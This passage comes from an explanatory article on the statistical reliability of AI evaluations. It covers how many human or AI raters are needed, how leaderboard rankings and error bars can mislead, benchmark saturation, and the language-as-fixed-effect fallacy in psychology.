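With five ratings per post, noise shrinks the measured gap between the models from its true value of 0.05 to about 0.006. Adding posts makes the estimate of that smaller gap more precise, but only more ratings per post make the gap larger. In this example, 2,500 ratings would usually separate the models if each of 25 posts received 100, but usually would not if each of 500 posts received five. The extra raters are only part of the reason. As in the simulations by Homan and colleagues, each model also gives more responses when the number of ratings per post rises, which reduces the noise in its own average.

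The simulation also understates the value of more tasks, because Model B is a distorted copy of A and neither has particular strengths. Real systems do, and a test with 25 posts might happen to suit one of them. The translation study used real systems, so it includes this effect, and its advice is the better guide to ranking systems by average quality. That advice may not apply to untrained raters, though. Riley and colleagues cite 2015 work by Graham and others that called for at least 15 crowd ratings per item, but that work aimed for an accurate score for each short segment of text, which is closer to the propaganda example.

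Later work by the same research group spells out how the number of judges needed depends on the measure. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends adding items to match the majority vote, and adding raters, often more than ten per item, to capture the range of opinion. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that, for every dataset tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. That is far below the 25,000 ratings implied by 1,000 items with 25 raters each. Both figures can be right, because the lower one is for the most favourable measure and division of ratings, and because both depend on how different the researchers made the two simulated models.

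### When the same people rate many items

These simulations treat every rating as coming from a new person. In practice, each person rates many items, and someone who considers few things unsafe will probably apply that standard to all of them.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters. Their main dataset was DICES, in which 123 people from varied backgrounds rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. They simulated studies from these ratings either by drawing a separate set of raters for each conversation or by drawing one set of people and using their ratings of every conversation. The second method keeps each person's rating habits intact. As before, model A resembled the raters, and model B was a copy of model A with some responses changed at random.

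With 30% of B's responses changed and mean absolute error as the measure, both methods could distinguish the models with 1,000 ratings. But the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 once the simulation kept track of individuals, because it then mattered how many different people gave the ratings. Raters' personal standards average out over 1,000 people if 40 new people rate each of 25 conversations, but over only 40 if the same people rate all 25.

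The optimum could be higher than 100, which was the largest number the researchers tested. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, 100 ratings per conversation also leaves only ten conversations. That may be enough to detect random changes to a model's responses, but it would be a very narrow sample of the ways real systems can be unsafe.

Smaller differences between the models made individual habits more important.

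| Data and measure | Share of B's responses changed | Ratings needed, new raters for each item | Ratings needed, keeping track of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 30% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| DICES, accuracy against the majority vote | 20% | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |
| Toxicity comments, mean absolute error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |
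| Toxicity comments, accuracy against the majority vote | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |

For the toxicity comments, each group of raters had scored one batch of 20 comments, so keeping track of raters meant preserving those batches. Taking the batches into account raised the required number of ratings up to fivefold. The researchers tested only certain totals, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true ratio in the last row could be anywhere from about two to ten.

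Scoring comments in separate batches adds error because differences in the raters' strictness can't be told apart from differences between the batches. Suppose raters differ in strictness by a standard deviation of half a point, and five people rate each batch. The group's average strictness then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√5, or 0.22 points, and it shifts the scores of all 20 comments in the batch together. Over five batches with 25 different people, the error in the overall average is 0.10 points. If each of the 100 comments had its own five raters, 500 people in all, the error would be 0.02 points.

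If one batch contains only system A's answers and another only system B's, differences in raters' strictness add an error of 0.32 points to the gap between the two systems. These differences cancel out if every batch contains both systems' answers to the same tasks. An evaluator can therefore safely use separate groups of raters for many comparisons, but should divide the work by task and never by system.

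It also helps if the groups of raters overlap. For the German translations, Riley and colleagues rotated seven raters through seven sets of documents, so that neighbouring sets shared two of their three raters. Evaluators can also subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores and divide by the scores' standard deviation. This improved stability most when the assignment of raters was poor, and only modestly when each rater had scored all systems on the same documents. But it can remove real differences in quality if one rater happened to receive worse translations than another.

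When a dataset has only a few ratings per item, an analysis of it can miss the need for more. When Pandita and colleagues reduced DICES to five raters and repeated the analysis, the results looked much like those for the toxicity comments, which also have about five ratings each. Resampling the same five people hundreds of times cannot reproduce the variety of a larger population. The finding that a single rating per toxicity comment is best for measuring accuracy may therefore be partly a result of how the data were collected.

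### Experts, crowd workers and AI judges

The number of judges needed also depends on who they are. *LongEval* (2023) asked people to detect errors that researchers had planted in summaries. Crowd workers selected for their good records were right 62% of the time, and agreement among three of them was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with an agreement of 0.71. If the crowd workers' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of about 27 of them would match one freelancer, but if they tend to miss the same errors, no number of them might be enough.

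The most direct comparison of people with AI judges uses the dataset from *SummEval* (2020), in which 16 systems summarized 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written about summarization scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

For each kind of judge, Anand divided the variance from judges favouring different systems, σ²(sj), by the variance from real differences between systems, σ²(s). The ceiling for a single judge is 1/(1 + this ratio).

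| Judges | Ratio | Ceiling for one judge | Judges for a coefficient of 0.8 with unlimited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.88 to 0.93 | 1 |
| Experts | 0.34 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Crowd workers | 0.67 | 0.60 | 3 |

Averaging three experts' scores reduces their ratio to 0.11, about the same as for one AI judge. The figure of three crowd workers is too optimistic for any real study, because their scores barely distinguished the systems. The variance between systems in the crowd workers' scores was about 0.002, a standard deviation of less than 0.05 points on the five-point scale, whereas the systems' average coherence scores from experts ranged from 2.28 to 4.18. Even a little noise from other sources would therefore overwhelm the crowd workers' ranking.

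Ordinary agreement statistics would not have revealed this. Agreement among the crowd workers was 0.49, higher than the experts' 0.41 in their first round, yet the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. The crowd workers gave similar scores for all four qualities, perhaps because they based each score on an overall impression. When a summary repeated phrases, the experts marked it down for fluency, while the crowd workers marked it down for factual consistency.

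The experts' agreement with each other rose to 0.71 in a second round, when they could see each other's scores and reviewed those that differed by more than two points. Some of the changes fixed obvious mistakes. But raters who see each other's scores are no longer independent, so three new experts working separately would probably agree less than these experts did in the final dataset.

Anand's comparison covers one quality in one summarization task, and Anand acknowledges that it probably makes AI judges look better than they are. The systems date from 2020 or earlier, and telling them apart is a different problem from telling current models apart. The ratio also measures only whether judges agree with each other. In every combination of AI judges and articles that Anand tried, the judges' top three systems included on average only 23% to 32% of the experts' top three, compared with 19%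 for a random choice. So even if a single AI judge is as consistent as three experts on this task, it may not be able to replace them.

Human raters were more reliable than AI raters in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. With two tasks, two human raters gave a coefficient of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for two AI raters. The AI raters differed more in which students they favoured, which affects the ranking. The human raters differed more in strictness, but a stricter rater lowers every student's score and leaves the order unchanged. The human estimate comes from two raters, so another pair could give a noticeably different result.

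*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares people and AI models as translation judges and includes a full error classification covering 70 language pairs. It warns that a standard test of whether an AI model can replace a human rater becomes unreliable when the human raters agree poorly with each other. An evaluator in that position needs to improve or enlarge the human panel before concluding anything about the AI judge.

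### When disagreement is part of the result

All of these calculations treat disagreement between raters as error. That is reasonable for mistakes planted in a summary, since the researchers know the right answer. But with offensive jokes or unsafe advice, two careful readers may judge the same response differently because they have different experiences or values. Korn and Welty argue that on such subjects not every input has one right label, and that a benchmark should measure the pattern of disagreement.

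In generalizability theory, the universe of raters and the quantity of interest depend on what is being judged. For translation errors, the universe might be all qualified translators, and a careful evaluator trains them to apply the same standard. For offensiveness, it might be everyone who could encounter the response, and the result is the share of them who object, or how that share varies between groups, rather than a single score. Training these raters to agree, or letting them see each other's scores, would remove the differences the study is meant to find.

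A few raters cannot estimate the share of people who find a response offensive. Suppose that share is 30%. The majority of a five-person panel will judge the response "not offensive" 84% of the time and "offensive" the other 16%. In either case, readers who see only the published label can't tell how divided people are.

To estimate the share within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs

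n = 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.96/0.10)² = 81 raters

for that one response, or 323 for a margin of five points. The same 81 people can rate other responses too, so the number of people doesn't have to grow with the number of responses. But every estimate will then share whatever is unusual about those 81 people.

Claims about groups require more raters. If 30% of one group and 45% of another find a response offensive, an evaluator needs about 160 raters from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DICES, with 123 raters, is too small to establish such a difference on a single conversation, although it can reveal consistent differences across many conversations. D3code, another dataset used by Pandita and colleagues, has 4,309 raters from 21 countries. Estimating the share of people in each country who find one response offensive, to within ten percentage points, would take about 1,700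 ratings in total if the share is near 30% everywhere.

Who the raters are matters as much as how many there are. A thousand raters from one country provide a precise estimate for that country but no information about the other 20. To average over several populations, the evaluator must also decide how much weight to give each one. Weighting countries by population and weighting them equally can lead to different conclusions about which system is more offensive, and adding raters doesn't settle which weighting to use.

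Some disagreement on subjective questions is still error, because people misread responses, get tired or click the wrong button. As with AI judges, an evaluator needs repeated ratings to separate these slips from lasting differences. If some people rate the same responses again after a delay, their opinions should usually recur, but their slips usually should not. If most of the disagreement recurs, the evaluator should report it as a difference of opinion and sample the relevant groups. If most of it disappears, clearer instructions or more careful raters would be a better use of money than a larger panel.

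Evaluators can do this kind of analysis only if they keep the individual ratings and a code that identifies each rater. Pandita and colleagues note that dataset creators often combine three to five ratings into one label before release, and that public benchmarks often omit rater codes. *LongEval* surveyed 43 papers on long summaries and found that 16 did not state what kind of people had done the rating.

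## How reliable are current benchmarks and leaderboards?

Leaderboards average each system's scores on several benchmarks and rank the systems by that average. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to one of the largest, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, using data on more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks), MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics), GPQA (difficult science questions), MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

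### What the scores vary with

Each observation in the G study is one model's score on one benchmark. The facets are the benchmark, the architecture (the base model's family and generation), the deployment type (such as chat tuning or merging with other models) and the contributor. The contributor facet combines the account that submitted the model with whether the model and its base model are still available.

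| Source | Share of variance | Role in a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | Cancels out |
| Contributor | 8.6% | Difference between models |
| Architecture | 4.2% | Difference between models |
| Deployment type | 1.9% | Difference between models |
| Interactions among the last three | 12.5% | Difference between models |
| Interactions with the benchmark | 14.8% | Error |
| Remainder | 15.0% | Mostly error |

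Benchmark difficulty is the largest component, but it is a main effect, so it cancels out of the ranking as long as every model takes all six benchmarks. The relative error consists of the interactions with the benchmark and the remainder, which together make up 0.298 of the variance. Differences between models make up 0.272. Averaging over six benchmarks divides the error by six, so the published components imply

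Eρ² = 0.272/(0.272 + 0.298/6) = 0.85

The index of dependability, which counts difficulty as error, would be 0.69. Both figures are rough because they describe groups of models that share an architecture, contributor and deployment type. Lasting differences between models in the same group go into the remainder and count as error.

The contributor explains about twice as much variance as the architecture. Contributors still explained more when Hardy and colleagues grouped the models more finely or more coarsely, but the 95% intervals overlap (3% to 13% for contributors and 2% to 10% for architectures). The contributor facet reflects training data, computing budget and tuning skill, along with less interesting differences such as missing documentation. A company choosing a model can treat much of this variation as information about quality, but it is noise to a researcher comparing architectures.

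Hardy and colleagues also tested whether the leaderboard's tasks provide independent evidence. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that explain why models tend to pass or fail the same tasks. Once the analysis accounts for the right abilities, a model's result on one task should not help predict its result on another. They tried six structures for these abilities, including one with a general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark. In every case, errors on some pairs of tasks remained correlated. Randomly reassigning tasks to benchmarks hardly worsened the fit of that structure (an index with a maximum of 1 fell from 0.84 to 0.80), so benchmark membership explains only part of what tasks have in common. The leaderboard's thousands of tasks therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would, and clustering them by benchmark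 would not fully correct the error bars.

Researchers also use leaderboards to estimate how much models improve with size. In the raw scores, the benefit of size varied widely between benchmarks, contributors and architectures, with a standard deviation equal to 94% of its average. If these benefits are normally distributed, larger models would score lower than smaller ones in about one case in seven. The benefit of size for general ability was much more consistent. A leaderboard can therefore support the claim that larger models are generally more capable, but not a precise prediction for any one benchmark.

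### The top of the ranking

Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by estimated general ability, taking account of size, deployment type and contributor. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original. But of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1%, only one stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth.

A correlation of 0.86 does not by itself explain why so few of the top 1% stayed there. If the two sets of scores were jointly normal, nearly half would have stayed, and 64% of the bottom 1% did stay in theirs. Something must have raised the leading models' averages in particular, and it may not have been random error. The adjusted ranking leaves out skills specific to one benchmark. Models with a chat template, which usually indicates instruction tuning, did much better on the skill specific to IFEval but slightly worse on general ability. A model that reached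 the top by following instructions well would therefore fall in the adjusted ranking, even though many users want that skill. The leaderboard is good evidence that a model belongs near the top, but which model comes first depends heavily on how the ranking combines the benchmarks.

Selective reporting can also affect which models rank highest. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Messing cites a 2025 finding by Singh and colleagues that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the highest-scoring one. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Messing also cites a study in which removing fewer than ten of roughly 60,000 votes changed which model ranked first.

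### How often ordinary error bars miss

Evaluators usually calculate a confidence interval from the variation between tasks, using one prompt wording, one judge and one temperature. Messing tested this method by calculating an interval for each of 45 combinations of settings and checking whether each interval contained the average over all the combinations or, for MMLU, the average for the system in question. The corrected intervals also allow for the choice of settings.

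| Evaluation | Shortfall in the ordinary standard error | Ordinary 95% intervals that contain the average | Corrected intervals that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| Safety ratings | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| Ratings of political ideology | 41% | 49% | 93% |

If an evaluator picked one combination for the ideology ratings, its interval would miss the average about half the time. The judges differed in how conservative they considered the same responses, and that difference affects every rating in the average. For safety, one interval in five missed the average.

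MMLU has the largest shortfall in the standard error, 57%, but no loss of coverage. Messing explains that coverage held up because the prompt wording hardly affected two of the three systems. The 57% is probably too high for ordinary wordings. It comes from a version of the paper that used five MMLU wordings, and Messing later excluded the one under which many replies broke off before giving an answer. In the later analysis, the choice of questions accounts for about 80% of the error variance, so an interval based only on the questions would be about 11% too narrow (1 − √0.8 ≈ 0.11).

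The coverage figures would be lower for both kinds of interval if the target were the average over new tasks. Each interval only had to contain an average for the same tasks, so luck in the choice of tasks could not cause a miss.

Messing left out a version of the ideology study in which judges chose between two responses, because the three judges gave incompatible answers. In that version, only 24% of ordinary intervals and 31% of corrected ones contained the judges' average. When judges disagree that much, a wider interval around their average doesn't help much, and the evaluator needs to find out why they disagree.

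Adding tasks can reduce coverage, the share of confidence intervals that contain the correct value. In a simulation by Messing, coverage of ordinary intervals was 45% with 20 tasks and 5% with 2,000. The choice of wording, judge and temperature typically moved the average by about 0.2 points. The 95% margin of error from task sampling was about ±0.15 points with 20 tasks but only ±0.015 with 2,000, so the larger study's interval was usually too narrow to include the correct value. Using several wordings raised coverage to about 52%, also using several judges raised it to 84%, and also using several temperatures brought it to the intended level. Messing made the three effects similar in size, so the exact percentages don't apply to real benchmarks.

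### Are published gains large enough to measure?

Anand compared the gains that papers report with the smallest differences their benchmarks can detect. Anand recovered 157 usable comparisons from 227 papers that used AI judges to compare systems. Of the comparisons, 60 used scores that Anand could convert to a scale from 0 to 5, 53 used win rates, and 44 used scales that Anand could not convert.

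The conversion matters because scales differ in length. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, so a gain of 0.2 points is 0.2/9 of the scale, or 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 5. After conversion, the median of the 60 gains was 0.28 points, and the middle half ran from 0.13 to 0.63. With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of tasks, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.41 points on AlpacaEval 2 to 1.24 on Anand's own selected tasks.

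Seventeen of the 60 gains were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points. All 17 were below 0.54, the minimum detectable difference for MT-Bench's 80 tasks. Only the benchmark is the same on both sides of this comparison, although Anand describes it as strictly like-for-like. Anand's minimum detectable difference comes from a general scoring guide and nine judges, including a deliberately weak one. For 30 tasks, MT-Bench's own scoring method lowered the minimum detectable difference only from 0.61 to 0.56, so the scoring guide makes little difference to the result.

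The choice of judges matters more. A paper may claim only that its own judge prefers the new system. Differences between judges then stop counting as error, and Anand's variance components give a limit of

1.96 × √(2 × 0.653/80) = 0.25 points

where 0.653 is the sum of the components that more tasks can reduce. The median gain of 0.17 is still too small to detect, but some of the 17 gains may be large enough. The finding is therefore strong for claims that should hold under other judges and weaker for claims about one judge.

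Of all 60 gains, 60% fall below the limit measured on AlpacaEval 2 (0.41), and 73% fall below the one measured on Arena-Hard (0.61). Anand calls this range an upper bound because the measured limits are probably too high for the published studies. Many of those studies used more than the 30 tasks in Anand's standard comparison, and a benchmark's own scoring method can separate systems better than Anand's general one. But Anand also points out that most of the 60 gains come from custom tests whose limits nobody has measured. A small custom test could have a higher limit than AlpacaEval 2, so the upper bound is plausible but not guaranteed.

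Win rates show a similar pattern. The median gain among the 53 comparisons was 7.0 percentage points, but an evaluation with one judge could detect only differences of about 10 points or more, whether it used the 500 tasks of Arena-Hard or the 805 of AlpacaEval 2. Thirty-seven of the gains (70%) were too small to detect with one judge, and 27 (51%) were too small to detect with two.

A gain below the limit can still be real. Anand tested pairs of answer sets from the same system, for which the true difference is zero, and the usual method found a significant difference only 2.5% of the time. Significance tests therefore produce few false alarms. More often, evaluations are too imprecise to confirm the modest gains that papers claim.

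### What papers disclose

Readers need to know how evaluators measured a gain to judge whether it exceeds measurement error. Anand used five queries fixed in advance to find 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, then sampled 320. An AI model successfully coded 312 of them, and 227 of those reported using AI judges to compare systems.

| What the paper states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which model was the judge | 91.2% |
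| The number of tasks | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| The exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control for the order of answers | 15.9% |

The caption of Anand's table gives the number of papers as 92, but the text gives 227, and the percentages fit 227. For example, 159 of 227 papers is 70.0%, while no whole number out of 92 rounds to 70.0%. The 92 appears to be left over from an earlier sample of 120 papers. For that sample, Anand reports that 20.7% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation, which matches 19 of 92.

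Some of these rates are more dependable than others. A person coded 30 of the papers without seeing the AI model's answers. The two disagreed on only one paper about repetition, but the figure for repetition may still be too high because it includes papers that repeated a comparison only to reverse the order of the answers. The person counted 73% of the 30 papers as reporting the judge's exact version, while the AI model counted 53%, because the person accepted less specific descriptions. Estimates of the share of papers that report any uncertainty range from 46% to 67%.

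Only 146 of the 227 papers (64%) state both the judge and the number of tasks, the minimum needed to estimate a detectable difference. Anand found that 40% of the gains in such papers exceeded the limit for MT-Bench, compared with 24% in other papers. Anand takes this as a sign that better-documented claims are more reliable. But the two groups contain only 35 and 25 gains, so the 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 23 points and could easily be chance.

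### Why reliability depends on the systems compared

As with the Californian pupils, a benchmark's reliability coefficient depends on how much the systems tested differ in ability. The Open LLM Leaderboard includes models of very different sizes, and Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of all variation in its scores to size. If the models had only a tenth as much variance between them and the error stayed the same, the coefficient of 0.85 would fall to

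0.0272/(0.0272 + 0.298/6) = 0.35

The same reasoning applies to Gringras's coefficient of 0.251 for safety scores, which came from five models, four of them with similar averages.

People most often want to compare the leading systems, which usually have similar scores. Anand recalculated the variance components using only ten current frontier models, each with three prompt configurations.

| Task set | Share of variance due to systems, full range | Share, frontier models only |
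|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| Anand's selected tasks | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 2.8% |

Anand's selected tasks separated the full range of systems well but barely separated the frontier models. Arena-Hard still separated the frontier models, although that result is based on only 17 tasks.

Neighbouring systems are even harder to separate. Among the top ten in Anand's data, the average gap between one system and the next was only 0.010 to 0.013 points. An evaluation with one judge would put two systems this close in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and three judges would hardly help. For practical purposes these systems are tied, and a leaderboard could give them the same rank.

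The minimum detectable difference can mislead when evaluators compare benchmarks, because it does not depend on how much the systems vary. With 30 tasks and one judge, it is 0.63 points for MT-Bench and 0.71 for Arena-Hard, so MT-Bench looks more precise. But scores on Arena-Hard are more spread out, and its coefficient is 0.74, compared with 0.46 for MT-Bench. If scores are normally distributed, about 31% of pairs of systems would differ detectably on Arena-Hard and about 15% on MT-Bench. The minimum detectable difference is best for checking a gain on one benchmark, but evaluators choosing between benchmarks should also consider how far apart the systems of interest score on each.

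### When the best systems approach the maximum score

A high overall coefficient can hide the fact that a benchmark barely separates its best systems. To reveal this, Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for reliability at a particular level of ability θ:

ρ(θ) = 1 − 1/[I(θ) × σ²(s)]

Here σ²(s) is the variance in ability between systems, measured in log-odds, and I(θ) is the sum of P(1 − P) over the tasks. The table applies the formula to a benchmark with 200 equally hard tasks. A zero means the error variance is at least as large as the real variance.

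| Chance of passing each task | Reliability, wide range of systems (variance 1) | Reliability, closely matched systems (variance 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 98% | 0.74 | 0 |
| 99.5% | 0 | 0 |

The leading systems now score close to the maximum on MMLU. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several frontier models score above 90%, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report MMLU scores. The paper notes that developers may also omit a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

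MMLU has about 14,000 questions, enough to detect small differences between systems on those questions. The gap between a system at 92% and one at 91% has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points, so a one-point lead is statistically significant. But when Kostić and colleagues replaced words in the questions with synonyms, the gap between two strong models changed by as much as 1.4 points. A one-point lead near the top of MMLU may therefore disappear when the questions are reworded.

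*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classifies 29 of 60 benchmarks as saturated, meaning that their leading systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. If the leading systems are indistinguishable but still far from that score, the benchmark has stagnated, and better systems may spread the scores out again. For each benchmark, the paper divides the gap between the first and fifth systems by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then calculates a saturation index of exp(−R²). An index near 1 means that the top five are practically tied.

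That count depends on an unusual assumption. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error from the square root of the number of tasks, rather than the number itself, so that the largest benchmarks would not dominate the results. MMLU's 14,000 questions then count as about 118. If its first and fifth systems score 92% and 91%, the saturation index is 0.93, which is classed as very high. Using all 14,000 questions would make it almost zero. The square root is a crude allowance for errors that extra tasks don't remove, such as the effect of wording. Using the full number of tasks left the benchmarks in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are closest to saturation than about how many have reached it.

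The index also uses the highest observed score as the ceiling, so it does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. When the index is high, it is worth checking whether few unsolved tasks remain or whether the remaining tasks are too hard for current systems.

Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and benchmarks written by experts lasted longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to rule out a benefit.

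Evaluators usually respond to saturation by building a harder benchmark, but good ones are becoming more difficult to build. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities AI systems need for AI research are getting harder to measure.

A benchmark can also stop being useful before systems reach its maximum. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's tests are flawed and that some of its material has leaked into training data. Neither problem necessarily lowers a reliability coefficient. A system that has memorized the solutions will pass the same tasks on every run, so its lead over systems that have not will be repeatable. To detect memorization, evaluators have to check the answers for signs of it or give the systems new problems.

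## How do results from narrow tests come to be stated too broadly?

An evaluator can follow standard practice at every step and still publish a claim that is much too general. This happens when the evaluator holds a facet at one value, calculates an error bar that can't include variation in that facet, and then leaves the facet out of the conclusion.

### How the variance disappears

Say one judge scores systems A and B on the same n tasks. A's lead on task t is

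d(t) = Δ + b + e(t)

where Δ is A's average lead over all acceptable judges and tasks, b is this judge's particular liking for A, and e(t) is everything that changes from task to task. Evaluators usually calculate the standard error from how far the single leads lie from their average:

d(t) − average of d = e(t) − average of e

The judge's preference b shifts the average lead but not the deviations from that average, so the error bar does not reflect it. The interval is correct for Δ + b, which is A's lead according to this judge, and is wrong only when someone reads it as an interval for Δ.

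Adding tasks makes that misreading worse. In the following invented example, e(t) has a standard deviation of 1 point, and b has a standard deviation of 0.1 across judges.

| Tasks | Reported 95% margin | Margin that allows for the judge | Reported intervals that contain Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.39 | ±0.44 | 92% |
| 100 | ±0.20 | ±0.28 | 83% |
| 400 | ±0.10 | ±0.22 | 62% |
| 1,600 | ±0.05 | ±0.20 | 37% |
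| 10,000 | ±0.02 | ±0.20 | 15% |

As tasks are added, the reported interval shrinks around Δ + b, so it excludes Δ more often, just as coverage fell in Messing's simulation. If A and B are equally good over all judges, an evaluator with 25 tasks will report a significant difference 8% of the time, while one with 1,600 tasks, whose study looks more rigorous, will do so 63% of the time.

Results also come to be stated more broadly as people summarize them. The full result might be that A beat B by 0.15 points on 1,600 customer emails, according to one judge with one scoring prompt, in March. In the abstract this becomes "A writes better customer emails", and in a news story "A writes better". Each version is shorter because it leaves out a facet of the test. Benchmark names also encourage broad claims. Hardy and colleagues note that people treat a benchmark score as a measure of an ability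 such as "reasoning", when the same total can mix general ability, skills specific to that benchmark, redundant tasks and quirks of the evaluation in unknown proportions.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued about this mistake for more than fifty years. A typical experiment might have tested whether people read nouns faster than verbs by showing 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 50 people. The usual analysis averaged each person's reading times over the words and checked whether the difference was consistent across people. A significant result meant that other people would probably also read those 20 nouns faster than those 20 verbs. Researchers reported it as a fact about nouns and verbs in general, although the chosen nouns might just have been easier words.

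Herbert Clark named this error in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Edmund Coleman had raised the problem in 1964, as the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* notes, but Clark's paper made it well known. Clark's practical remedy was to run two analyses. One gives a statistic F₁ for how consistent the effect is across people, and the other gives F₂ for how consistent it is across words. The two combine into

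min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 9 and F₂ is 5, min F′ is 3.2. With around 40 people and 40 words, a value of about 4 is needed for significance at the 5% level, so the effect passes both separate tests and fails the combined one. The reason is clearer when the formula is turned upside down, because 1/min F′ = 1/F₁ + 1/F₂. Each F compares the size of the effect with one source of error, so adding the reciprocals adds the errors from people and from words. Generalizability theory adds error variances for the same reason. (The formula counts the leftover noise twice, which is why it gives a minimum.)

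Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that, in extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. In the invented judge example, the false-positive rate reaches that level, 50% instead of 5%, at about 740 tasks. But they also found that min F′ was very conservative when words differed little or when people responded to the treatment in much the same way. Correcting for variation that hardly exists makes real effects harder to detect, so it helps to measure the variation first.

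Later critics disputed whether the correction was always necessary. Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues argued, according to Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides on the debate, that experimenters seldom pick words at random. They match the two sets for properties such as length and frequency, or rotate the words so that each appears in every condition. If they do this carefully, differences between words cause little bias, and F₁ may be enough. Raaijmakers and colleagues also saw no justification for the common practice of accepting an effect whenever F₁ and F₂ were both significant.

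Giving two AI systems the same tasks is a form of matching, but it can't remove the interaction between systems and tasks. Raaijmakers returned to a version of this problem in *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003), which considers what happens when only some of the items in a balanced design show the effect.

The same error turned up in brain imaging, where researchers show people sets of pictures or words in a scanner. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reanalysed existing datasets with the stimuli treated as random. The standardized effects were much smaller than in the usual analysis, despite fairly large samples of people, probably because the experiments used few stimuli. The paper argues that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five very different people with five others, yet many make essentially that comparison with stimuli.

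In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extended the criticism from words and pictures to every feature of a study that could have been different. Yarkoni argued that a verbal hypothesis and its statistical model must refer to roughly the same set of hypothetical observations. The claim "A is better at coding" covers other tasks, harnesses, prompts and dates, but a statistical model that treats only the tasks as random covers just other tasks in the same harness, with the same prompt, on the same date. According to Yarkoni, much of psychology fails this requirement, and researchers should either draw narrower conclusions or build more variation into their studies.

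The journal published replies with the article, some of which supported its diagnosis and proposed ways to act on it. In *Exposing and overcoming the fixed-effect fallacy through crowdsourced science*, Cyrus-Lai and colleagues (2022) suggested having many research teams study the same question independently, so that no single team's choices decide the result. Bear and Phillips (2022) were more sceptical. In *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability*, they argued that the variation between stimuli is systematic in many common designs, so treating it as random is inappropriate and does not justify a general conclusion. Their objection also applies to AI benchmarks, because few of them draw their tasks at random.

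### How benchmark designers choose tasks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks, which is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. The benchmarks came from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. The team used keywords and an AI screening step to narrow down 46,114 articles, and 29 experts read those that remained. Experts who reviewed the same benchmark agreed only moderately, so the review's percentages are approximate.

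| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Chose tasks at random from a defined set, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Chose tasks only at random | 7.0% |
| Took tasks only from whatever data were easily available | 12.3% |
| Took some tasks from easily available data and chose others differently | 27.0% |
| Offered some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

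The two rows on easily available data add up to 39.3%. Elsewhere in the paper, Bean and colleagues give an overall figure of 27.0% for convenience sampling, which seems to exclude benchmarks that used only convenience sampling.

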